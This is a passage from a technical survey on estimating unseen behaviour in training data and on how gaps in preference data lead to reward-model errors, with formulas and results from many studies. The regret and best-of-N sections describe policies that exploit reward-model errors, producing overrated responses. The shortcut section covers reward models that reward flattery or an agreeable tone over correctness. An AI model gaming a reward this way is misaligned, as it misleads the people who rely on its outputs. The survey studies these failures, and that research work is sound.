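Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on simple language models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of singletons rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is one reason the errors didn't rise one for one. The researchers then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts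 and cut false statements by up to 40% at the same singleton rate. The relationship also changed with the type of model and the data. The singleton rate is therefore a useful warning, but it isn't enough to calculate the error.

### Why a reward model can escape the bound

One step in the proof seems especially relevant to reward models. Any language model can classify statements as true or false by accepting those to which it gives enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. Writing correct answers is therefore at least as hard as recognizing them, which is close to what a reward model does.

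The argument carries over to arbitrary facts. If a reward model has to choose between a right and a wrong birthday for someone who appears nowhere in its training, it will be right half the time. If 3% of all comparisons are like this, they will add errors in 1.5% of all comparisons. But "nowhere in its training" has to include pretraining, which usually covers far more facts than the preference dataset. A singleton count from the preference data alone would therefore overstate how many facts the reward model lacks.

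Most preferences are not arbitrary. For example, a judge might always prefer the shorter response. If every response counts as its own type, the missing mass is 100%, yet a reward model could learn this rule from a few hundred comparisons and never make a mistake. The singleton rate is therefore not a lower bound on a reward model's error. Real judgments combine general rules with arbitrary facts. A judge who dislikes false medical claims follows one general rule, but applying it requires knowing thousands of separate facts.

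Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study this middle ground in science, where known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others. Suppose each of the more plausible statements has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. When a model produces these statements, the expected ratio of true to false ones is between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, the model makes one discovery for every error on average.

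The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. They varied the share of singletons in the training data and counted how many correct answers the models proposed that were published only after their knowledge cutoff. A higher share of singletons led to more discoveries in both fields and in both model families they tried. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

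A high singleton rate predicts false birthdays in one setting and correct chemical formulas in another. In both, it indicates how often a model will go beyond its data. The model's accuracy in those cases depends on whether the subject has patterns that the model has learned.

### Checking Good-Turing on 49 million tokens

The largest direct check comes from a study of overfitting. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) investigated why some language models suddenly get worse on new text when they train on the same text a second time. They suspected the cause was continuations that never appeared in the training text. Here a species is a token (a word or part of a word) that follows a particular pair or triple of tokens.

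They estimated how often a pair seen once in training will have a new continuation next time by counting how often the two continuations differed for pairs seen twice. This is the leave-one-out check applied to one context at a time. They did the same for more common pairs and for triples, using 49.7 million tokens of training text. Then they measured the true rates on 49.1 million positions in separate text.

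| Context seen once in training | Estimated chance of a new continuation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 69.9% | 79.0% |
| Three tokens | 66.9% | 78.0% |

Across contexts seen between 1 and 1,000 times, the estimates were 87% to 89% of the measured rates for pairs, and 86% to 94% for triples. The Good-Turing estimates fell as contexts became more common, as the measured rates did, but they were always too low. Yu and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they split the training text in two and used one half to predict the other, so differences between the training text and the text used to measure the rates can't be the whole explanation. A likely cause is repetition within documents. When a phrase occurs twice in one article, it often continues the same way both times, which leaves fewer singletons and lowers the estimate.

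*Forking* also compared two models that had trained on the same text and had the same unseen fraction. One had a lookup table that stored a separate entry for each short context, and the other did not. Over the first three passes through the training text, the model without the table got better at predicting continuations it had never seen. The probability it typically gave to the right token rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270. For the model with the table, that probability fell from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 8,100.

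New continuations of token pairs made up 31% of the test positions but accounted for 72% of the extra loss of the model with the table compared with the other model. Good-Turing can therefore help identify where a model may fail, but the estimate would have been identical for the other model, which performed well.

### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a method they call KnowSum to estimate the total number of theorems each of nine language models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged names that led to the same page, and counted how often each theorem came up. They then used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin series to predict how many more theorems the model would name if they asked 100 times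 as many questions.

GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's estimate was higher because more of the theorems it named were rare in its answers. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports a similar reversal for passages that models had memorized from their training data. Pythia-1.4B at first produced more distinct passages than the larger Neo-6B, but its discovery rate fell faster and its total was lower, so an early discovery rate is a poor guide to the total.

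To validate KnowSum, the researchers shuffled each model's answers and used a half, a third or a quarter of them to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the true counts, and a similar test on disease names went equally well. These results are good evidence for extrapolating up to three times the sample size, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample size.

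Some of the paper's most striking figures come from a task without even that check. GPT-4o wrote search queries for 340 biomedical questions. Whenever a query found a document that experts had marked as relevant, the researchers credited the model with all the subject keywords attached to that document. The model was credited with 2,015 keywords, and KnowSum estimated a total of 9,676 by extrapolating from the 340 questions to 34,000 more. The species here are labels that indexers gave to documents, so the total depends on the questions and the library as well as on the model.

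KnowSum's formula makes such a figure sensitive to small changes in the counts. It uses only the numbers of keywords seen once, twice, and so on up to $k$ times, and $k$ was 8 for GPT-4o on this task. Each keyword seen once then adds 7.7 to the estimated number of unseen keywords, each seen twice subtracts 26.4, and each seen three times adds 52.4. If one keyword had appeared three times instead of twice, the estimate would have risen by about 79.

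In a related task, the researchers credited a model with a question's keywords when it answered the question correctly. For Mistral-7B, this gave 630 keywords and an estimated total of 6,596. The formula gives that total, to within one keyword, if all 630 were singletons and $k=10$, the value used for that model. The same singletons would give 5,451 with $k=8$ and 4,281 with $k=6$. Across all nine models, the "seen" share of keywords was 10% for the model with $k=10$, between 12% and 14% for those with $k=8$, and 15% for those with $k=6$, so the estimates on this task mostly reflect the choice of $k$.

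Li, Xin and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times the sample because the estimates stopped growing at around 80 times. But the formula makes the estimate level off even for a model that could produce an unlimited number of rare theorems. With $k=8$, the weight on each singleton can never exceed 8 however far one extrapolates, and the other weights level off too.

The totals also tended to rise with clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling. KnowSum therefore estimates how much a model would eventually produce with a given prompt and sampling settings, which may be much less than the model knows.

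### Prompt instructions and split paraphrases

Spangher and colleagues, whose counts of prompt instructions depended heavily on the grouping rule, used Chao1 to help estimate how much better a prompt could get if they kept looking for instructions to add. This requires estimating how many useful instructions remain and how much they would improve the prompt.

The first estimate was very uncertain. Chao1 gave a total of 337 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, but leaving out one sampling run changed that total to between 159 and 498, depending on which run was left out. A broader resampling test had a lower limit of 23. The draws were also not independent, because each run produced its instructions as a batch.

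The researchers also warn about paraphrases. Matching by shared words would count "be brief" and "keep it short" as two singletons when they are one doubleton. This mistake raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$, and Chao1 is very sensitive to it. With 30 singletons and 10 doubletons, Chao1 gives $30^2/20 = 45$ unseen types. If the grouping wrongly splits five of those doubletons, there are 40 singletons and 5 doubletons, and the estimate rises to $40^2/10 = 160$. Preference data contains many paraphrases, so grouping responses by wording will probably inflate the estimate in the same way.

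For the second estimate, Spangher and colleagues recorded the prompt's score as they added instructions one at a time, fitted a curve to the early scores, and predicted the later ones. The median error for predictions four to eight instructions ahead was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test measured how well they predicted the score and did not check whether Chao1 had the right number of instructions. The test was also fairly easy in places, because by the last fifth of each curve the score was rising by at most 0.0004 per instruction. Eight more instructions would therefore add at most about 0.003, far less than the typical error.

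The fitted ceilings did worse. Later scores should have exceeded a ceiling no more than 5% of the time, but they exceeded the basic version 27% of the time. Forcing the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far reduced this to 2.4% for predictions up to eight instructions ahead, when the fit used at least eight points.

On four of the five benchmarks examined, instructions found only once improved the score more than instructions found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gains were 2.7 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. A small missing mass can therefore include valuable behavior, and presumably harmful behavior as well.

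### How many meanings from a few answers?

Tests of whether to trust a single answer use much smaller samples. When a model is uncertain, its answers to a repeated question tend to differ in meaning. The number of distinct meanings is therefore a rough measure of uncertainty, but a sample of five answers may not include them all.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* estimates the total number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the Good-Turing estimate of sample coverage. If five answers express three meanings, two of which occur once, the estimated coverage is 3/5 and the estimated total is $3 \div 0.6 = 5$. If all five answers differ in meaning, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined.

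In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose SHADE, a method for such small samples. It gives less weight to singletons, which avoids the division by zero, and combines the result with a second count based on how strongly the answers imply one another. To test it, they drew 100 answers to each question, counted the distinct meanings, and tried to estimate that number from a subset of the answers. The table shows the average error.

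| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the meanings seen | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| Good-Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

With five answers, Good-Turing improved on simple counting by only about an eighth, while SHADE improved on it by about a third. The benchmark is itself a count, so it could be too low.

Better counts did not always make it easier to spot wrong answers. Pan and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance. With five answers, SHADE led with 69.4%, against 67.7% for counting meanings. With ten answers, SHADE stayed at 69.4%, while counting meanings reached 70.1% and a simple measure of how evenly the answers were spread reached 70.5%. All these methods are limited when a model confidently repeats the same mistake, because its answers all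 have one meaning and its estimated missing mass is therefore zero.

### Reserving room for answers never sampled

Conformal prediction deals with this limit by using a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each question, it returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method sets its threshold by checking how often its sets contain the correct answer on the calibration questions. If new questions come from the same source, the sets contain the correct answer about as often.

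A language model's samples may not include the correct answer. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a label called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not yet given. A prediction set with this label always contains the correct answer, but it is of little use. If the samples include the correct answer for 70 of 100 questions, at least 20 of the other 30 sets must include "Everything Else" to reach 90% coverage.

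The method uses the Good-Turing estimate of each question's missing mass to help decide whether its answer set needs the "Everything Else" label, and an estimate of how fast that mass is falling to decide when to stop sampling. If a question has three equally likely answers, a fourth sample lowers the expected missing mass by about 10 percentage points, but if it has a thousand, the drop is only about 0.1 points. The method therefore stops early both on easy questions and on those with too many likely answers to cover, and uses more of its samples on the questions in between. Noorani and colleagues prove that this policy minimizes the average missing mass for a given sampling budget when the model's answers follow the true distribution. Real models don't satisfy that condition exactly, but in tests with two language models on three sets of tasks, the method used "Everything Else" much less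 often than earlier methods did at the same coverage.

The 90% guarantee does not depend on the Good-Turing estimate. If the estimate is poor, calibration compensates by adding "Everything Else" to more sets, which makes them less useful but no less reliable. This is therefore the safest use of missing mass among these studies. The same design could suit a reward model that refers some responses to a human judge, but it would need judged responses from the policy in use. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so coverage could be well below 90% on one topic.

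### Short-range predictions and totals

The studies differ greatly in how far beyond the sample anyone checked the estimates.

| Study | Species | Sample | Check on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Token that follows a given context | 49.7 million tokens | Separate text of similar size; 6% to 14% too low |
| Li, Xin and colleagues, theorems | Theorem named by a model | 30,000 lists of 20 | Up to three times the sample; close match |
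| Li, Xin and colleagues, keywords | Keyword on a relevant document | 340 questions | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Meaning of an answer | 5 to 50 answers | 100 answers; SHADE off by 1.1 to 3.0 meanings |
| Spangher and colleagues | Instruction that changes a model's behavior | 180 instructions per benchmark | None for the number of instructions |

In these studies, short-range prediction works well. Good-Turing came within about 15% of the true rate of novelty in ordinary text, even though the tokens are far from independent. The smoothed series worked for up to three times the sample when the same model kept answering the same prompt. A company that buys another batch of labels on responses from the same policy is in a similar position, so it could reasonably use these methods to predict how many new behavior types the batch will contain.

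None of the studies confirms an estimated total. The estimate for Mistral changed by half depending on the number of terms in a formula, and the estimate for HotpotQA changed threefold depending on which sampling run the researchers left out. Anyone who reports how many behavior types a preference dataset is missing should show how much the estimate changes with such choices, and should use it to rank datasets only if the ranking stays the same across them.

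## When unseen behavior becomes reward error

An accurate estimate of what a dataset is missing isn't enough to predict how much harm the gap will do. For demonstration data, a theorem bounds the harm in terms of the missing mass. Preference data has no equally direct link between the two, because a reward model can correctly score a type of response that is absent from its data and incorrectly score one that appears there thousands of times.

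### What an imitator loses in unseen situations

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns by copying an expert. A task has $H$ steps. At each step the agent is in one of $|S|$ situations, or states, chooses an action, and earns between 0 and 1 point. The agent is given $N$ demonstrations of the expert doing the whole task, but doesn't see the points. It copies the expert's action wherever a demonstration shows one and acts arbitrarily everywhere else. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the agent can learn that action from one demonstration, so it can go wrong only in a state that no demonstration reached at that step.

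States correspond to species here. At any one step, the $N$ demonstrations give $N$ independent draws from the expert's distribution of states, so the expected missing mass is $\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^N$. Each term is largest when $p_s = 1/(N+1)$, where the state has enough probability to matter but is still rare enough for the demonstrations to miss, and this maximum is below $0.37/N$. Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly looser constant $4/9$ instead of 0.37. Summing over states then bounds the expected missing mass at each step by $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|/N$.

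A single wrong action can take the learner somewhere the expert never goes, where the demonstrations are no help. In the worst case it loses all its remaining points, of which there are at most $H$. Adding up the chance of a first mistake over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi^*) - E[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H} E[M_t] \;\le\; \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N},$$

where $J$ is the expected number of points, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, and $M_t$ is the missing mass at step $t$.

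With 1,000 states, 50 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the expected missing mass is at most 0.44% per step, and the learner loses at most 11 of its 50 points on average. A million demonstrations would reduce that limit to 1.1 points. Doubling the task to 100 steps, still with 100,000 demonstrations, raises the limit to 44 of 100 points, which doubles the share at risk from 22% to 44%.

These limits are averages over possible sets of demonstrations. For a single set, Rajaraman and colleagues build on McAllester and Ortiz's work to show with 95% confidence that the average missing mass over the 50 steps is below 1.1%, which corresponds to a loss of at most 27.5 points.

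On some tasks the loss is that large, apart from a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which every wrong action leads to a dead end with no more points, and every right action leads to a random new state, usually a common one but sometimes one of many rare ones. They prove that no learner can keep its loss below a constant multiple of $|S|H^2/N$ on every such task. Letting the learner question the expert during $N$ practice runs doesn't help, because its first wrong action takes it to the dead end, where it learns nothing more from that run. Knowing in advance how actions change the state does help, because the learner can then plan its way back. The limit then grows with $H^{3/2}$ instead of $H^2$, which for 50 steps makes it about seven times smaller, ignoring constants.

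A developer rarely knows $|S|$, but the first inequality uses the missing mass instead, which Good-Turing can estimate. At each step, the developer counts the demonstrations that share their state with no other demonstration and divides that count by $N$. If the result averages 0.1% over 50 steps, the estimated limit on the loss is $50^2 \times 0.001$, or 2.5 points.

This argument treats every state separately, so a demonstration in one state gives the learner no information about any other. That is far too pessimistic for language models. If the state is all the text so far, almost every state is new after a few sentences, and the bound is no tighter than the maximum possible loss. Language models and the reward models built from them do much better than that because they generalize from similar text.

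### How one comparison changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a single comparison changes the score of a response that isn't in it. A standard reward model, which they call explicit, converts a prompt and response into a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that the underlying language model computes. It then multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. If training adjusts only the weights, one step on a comparison between a chosen response with representation $h^+$ and a rejected one with $h^-$ changes the score of any other response, with representation $\bar h$, by

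$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; \bar h\cdot(h^+ - h^-).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference, so a comparison it already predicts well has little effect.

For example, let $h^+ = (3, 1)$ and $h^- = (1, 1)$, which differ by $(2, 0)$. An unseen response at $(2, 5)$ gains 4 units of score, one at $(-1, 4)$ loses 2, and one at $(0, 5)$ keeps the same score. None of them needs to share a word with the training comparison. The changes are improvements if good responses tend to have a high first number. The comparison provides no information about the second number, because it is the same for the chosen and rejected responses.

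Razin and colleagues tested this sharing with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and tested the models on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly. They also trained implicit reward models, which use the same language model and data but score a response by how much training has raised the probability of its exact words. These ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. Making one word more likely makes its alternatives less likely, including its synonyms.

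Both kinds of reward model were trained on the same data, so any statistic computed from the data alone is the same for both. An earlier section suggested counting two responses as the same type if labels on one would teach the model to score the other. By that standard, a response and its paraphrase are one type for the explicit model and two for the implicit one.

The advantage also depends on what is new about the response. When Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on general chat data, the explicit models handled responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish better, though they also lost some accuracy. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

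### Errors on well-covered behavior

A preference dataset might contain thousands of examples of each of four types of response: long and correct, short and correct, long and wrong, and short and wrong. If judges only compared two correct responses or two wrong ones, and preferred the longer one each time, a reward model that scores responses only by length would fit the data perfectly. It would also score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. The missing mass would be zero and every type would have plenty of labels, but no comparison would show how much correctness matters.

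*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the term *shortcut* for a feature, such as length, an agreeable tone or flattery, that correlates with the judges' choices but isn't what they want. A reward model that relies on a shortcut becomes much less accurate when the shortcut stops predicting the better response, even if the qualities people care about are as common as before. Held-out comparisons from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut still predicts the better response in them.

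Ye and colleagues report results for 13 reward models on RM-Bench, a test set with easy, normal and hard comparisons. In the hard ones, the worse response has the more impressive style. All 13 models scored between 80% and 91% on the easy comparisons, but ten scored below 50% on the hard ones. One model scored 90.7% on the easy comparisons and 34.5% on the hard ones, which means that the misleading style influenced it more than the content did.

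One of the 13 was the researchers' own model, PRISM, trained with a penalty on scores that follow length, tone, flattery and other suspected shortcuts. Its scores had almost no correlation with the three shortcuts they checked, and it had the best overall average. But its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 46.9%, against 46.6% for another model built on the same language model with different training data. Removing suspected shortcuts can therefore leave most of the errors on hard comparisons uncorrected.

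Counting unseen *pairs* of types could in principle reveal the gap in the four-type example, where no comparison sets a short, correct response against a long, wrong one. But the 900 types in the earlier example of 10,000 responses form 404,550 possible pairs, and that dataset contains at most 5,000 comparisons. Nearly all the pairs are therefore unseen, and most of those don't matter because the reward model can infer which type ranks higher from other comparisons.

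### The coverage coefficient

A reward model also makes larger errors in use if the policy often produces responses that are rare in its training data. The coverage coefficient measures this. In the version that Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use, let $q_i$ be the probability of type $i$ in the distribution behind the training data and $p_i$ its probability under the policy. Then

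$$C = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the two distributions are the same. If one type makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and 10% of the policy's responses, and the other types keep their relative proportions, $C$ is about 3.3. The simpler coefficient from the first section, which is the largest ratio $p_i/q_i$, would be 100.

Let $e_i$ be the error in the reward model's score for type $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the root-mean-square error over the training distribution. Writing the policy's average error as $\sum_i (p_i/\sqrt{q_i})(\sqrt{q_i}\,e_i)$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, as in the derivation of Chao1, gives

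$$\Big|\sum_i p_i e_i\Big| \le C\,\varepsilon.$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the reward model's estimate of the policy's average quality is off by at most 0.066. If all the error is in the rare type, the score for that type is off by 0.63 and the policy's average by 0.063, which is close to the limit. If instead every score is too high by 0.02, the policy's average is off by only 0.02. The coefficient is 3.3 in both cases, so it gives only an upper limit on the error.

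Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. A developer could lower the first by collecting labels on current users' prompts and the second by labeling a newer policy's responses.

Both factors are hard to calculate from data. The coefficient is infinite if the policy produces a type of response that the training distribution never produces, but a dataset of 10,000 responses usually can't distinguish such a type from a very rare one. The training error $\varepsilon$ is also hard to measure, because preference labels don't give true scores.

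A third version allows for generalization. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines it for a set $\mathcal R$ of possible reward models. For each reward model $r$ in the set, let $\delta_r$ be its error in the difference between two responses' scores. The coefficient is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{E_{\pi,\pi'}[\delta_r]}{\sqrt{E_{\text{data}}[\delta_r^2]}}\right\},$$

where the numerator compares responses from the policy $\pi$ with responses from a baseline policy $\pi'$. It is large if some reward model in the set fits the data well and still misjudges the policy. An unseen type adds nothing if every reward model that fits the data also scores that type correctly, so this coefficient can be small when the first two are infinite.

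The training method determines how many policies the data has to cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that RLHF can work if the data covers policies near the starting model. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, needs coverage of all possible policies for a comparable guarantee. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that pessimistic methods, which mark down whatever the data leaves uncertain, typically need coverage of just one good policy to guarantee a result nearly as good as that policy.

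### Why a small error can lead to a large regret

Developers use a reward model to choose between policies, so they need to know its *regret*, which is how much true quality they lose by choosing the highest-scoring policy instead of the best one.

A tiny average error can produce a large regret. Suppose the best responses have a true quality of 0.9, and the reward model scores everything correctly except for one type of response, which makes up one in a million training responses. That type has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.001, but the policy with the highest score produces only the overrated type, so the regret is 0.9. The coverage coefficient for that policy is 1,000, so the bound on the error in its average score is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, which is correct but too large to be useful.

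A low enough training error guarantees a low regret if no type is too rare in the training distribution. When every type has a probability of at least $q_{\min}$, no policy's coefficient can exceed $1/\sqrt{q_{\min}}$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{q_{\min}}$. The factor of 2 is there because the reward model can both overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. If the rarest type has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 with this bound requires a training error below 0.00005. For any training error above zero, a distribution with rare enough types allows nearly the maximum regret.

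Milder kinds of selection can also turn a small error into a larger regret. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the policy generates $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret is at least $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt N$. With a training error $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 and 100 responses, this lower bound is about 0.034, and quadrupling $N$ doubles it.

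Conversely, a reward model whose scores are all 0.3 too high has a large error but no regret, because it ranks every policy correctly. Accuracy, the share of comparisons the model ranks correctly, is unaffected by such a shift. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs reasonably large gaps between them.

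### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues approach the problem through the reward models that the data fails to rule out. Their measure, connectivity, looks for the two that disagree least on the training comparisons relative to how much they disagree on the responses that matter:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\ \frac{E_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q(f-g)}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of reward models under consideration, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to two responses. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between $f$ and $g$ on the training comparisons $P$. The denominator is their disagreement on the test distribution $Q$, given by the variance of $f-g$ across responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A connectivity near zero means two reward models can be almost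 identical on the training data and still differ greatly on the test distribution.

In the tabular case there is one prompt with $m$ responses, and each response has its own score. The responses are points in a graph, and a line joins two points if judges compared them, weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. With a uniform test distribution, the connectivity is $m$ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from these weights. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if only a weak link joins them.

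The responses A, B and C from the first section show how this works.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A with B only | 0 |
| A with B 99%, B with C 1% | 0.045 |
| A with B 50%, B with C 50% | 1.5 |
| All three pairs equally often | 3 |

The last three datasets all contain A, B and C, so nothing is missing from them, but their connectivity differs by a factor of up to 67. Long chains of comparisons are worse because errors add up across the links. For 100 responses, comparing each only with the next gives a connectivity of about 0.001, while comparing all pairs equally often gives about 2.

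In a real preference dataset, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so the graph is a collection of separate pairs and its connectivity is zero. A reward model can then relate responses from different pairs only through the features they share. In the linear case, where a score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is based on how much each combination of features varies within the training comparisons, divided by how much it varies within the test comparisons. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios, which equals the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$. The matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ contain the average squares and products of the feature differences in the training and test comparisons, respectively.

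The four-type dataset from earlier has two features, length and correctness, and its connectivity is zero because correctness never varies within a comparison. Replacing 1% of the comparisons with pairs that differ only in correctness raises the connectivity only slightly. If half the test comparisons differ only in length and half only in correctness, the two ratios are 0.99/0.5 and 0.01/0.5, and the connectivity is the smaller of the two, 0.02.

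#### The accuracy bound

A reward model ranks two responses correctly if its error in the difference between their scores is smaller than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. For any cutoff $k$, the model can therefore go wrong only on pairs whose margin is below $k$ or whose error is at least $k$. Markov's inequality limits the share of pairs with errors that large to the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times $\text{Comp}/\lambda$, where $\text{Comp}$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward models and shrinks as the dataset grows. Putting these together,

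$$\text{Accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(\text{margin}\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant.

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, 70% have a margin of at least 2, and $D\cdot\text{Comp}/\lambda$ is 0.04. The cutoff $k=1$ then guarantees an accuracy of at least 86%. If the connectivity is ten times lower, the same cutoff guarantees only 50%, while $k=2$ guarantees 60%. $\text{Comp}$ typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so making up for a tenfold drop in connectivity would take about a hundred times as much data. The theorem assumes that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the set of reward models includes one with the true scores.

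In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that connectivity was 3.3 when they drew the rejected responses at random, but only 0.03 when they strongly favored poor ones and 0.006 when they strongly favored good ones. A developer who keeps only the hardest comparisons could therefore make a dataset less informative. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee an accurate model.

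#### Four real datasets

For their test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from posts on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They trained a linear reward model for each dataset on fixed representations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses.

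| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity produced the two least accurate reward models, even though their margins were larger than SHP's. But connectivity does not fully predict the accuracy ranking. SHP has the highest connectivity but comes second in accuracy, 3.8 points behind UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, though the 0.8-point difference could be chance. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both high connectivity and large margins, and UltraFeedback is the only dataset of the four that does well on both.

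Four datasets are too few to establish this, because two explanatory factors can account for almost any ordering of four results. The margins also come from the trained reward models, which can inflate them by overfitting, while the theorem concerns the true margins.

Absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret. In the version that Pukdee and colleagues used for this test, connectivity should be 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set was 0.0009. Sampling error probably explains part of the gap. The representations have 4,096 dimensions, and connectivity depends on the worst combination of them, which may have little effect on accuracy. Comparing connectivity between datasets is therefore safer than looking for a value that counts as good enough.

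### Comparing connectivity with missing mass

| | Missing mass | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must supply | A rule for sorting responses into types | A set of reward models and a sample from the test distribution |
| Unseen type that shares features with seen types | Counts as missing | May be fully covered |
| Types that are common but never compared on some quality | Count as covered | Lower the connectivity, if the features represent that quality |
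| Behavior too rare to appear in the sample | Included in the estimate | Left out |
| Mislabeled comparisons | No effect | No effect |

Connectivity is a more relevant measure for a reward model because it accounts for generalization and for which responses the judges compared. However, it can be high even when the features leave out a quality that judges care about. Expanding the set of reward models can't raise connectivity, so if it is low for linear models, it will also be low for any larger set that includes them. But the larger set may contain a much better reward model.

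The two measures can be used together, because connectivity requires a sample of the target policy's responses, and that sample also has a missing mass. If 4% of the sampled responses are singletons, the calculation leaves out types that make up about 4% of the policy's responses, and high connectivity on the rest gives no assurance about them.

### Reward models on unfamiliar policies and preferences

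Experiments with language models show that a reward model can be accurate on familiar data but unhelpful on a new policy's responses. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained separate reward models on responses from a Llama 3 model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the smaller Qwen3 policy they planned to improve. Each reward model improved on held-out data from its own source. But the two trained on other models' responses brought no improvement on the final tasks, even though one of those models was stronger than the policy. The researchers suggest poor generalization as a possible cause.

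Reweighting old data can partly correct for a change of policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to training responses that the current policy is more likely to generate. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the original policy was to generate each response.

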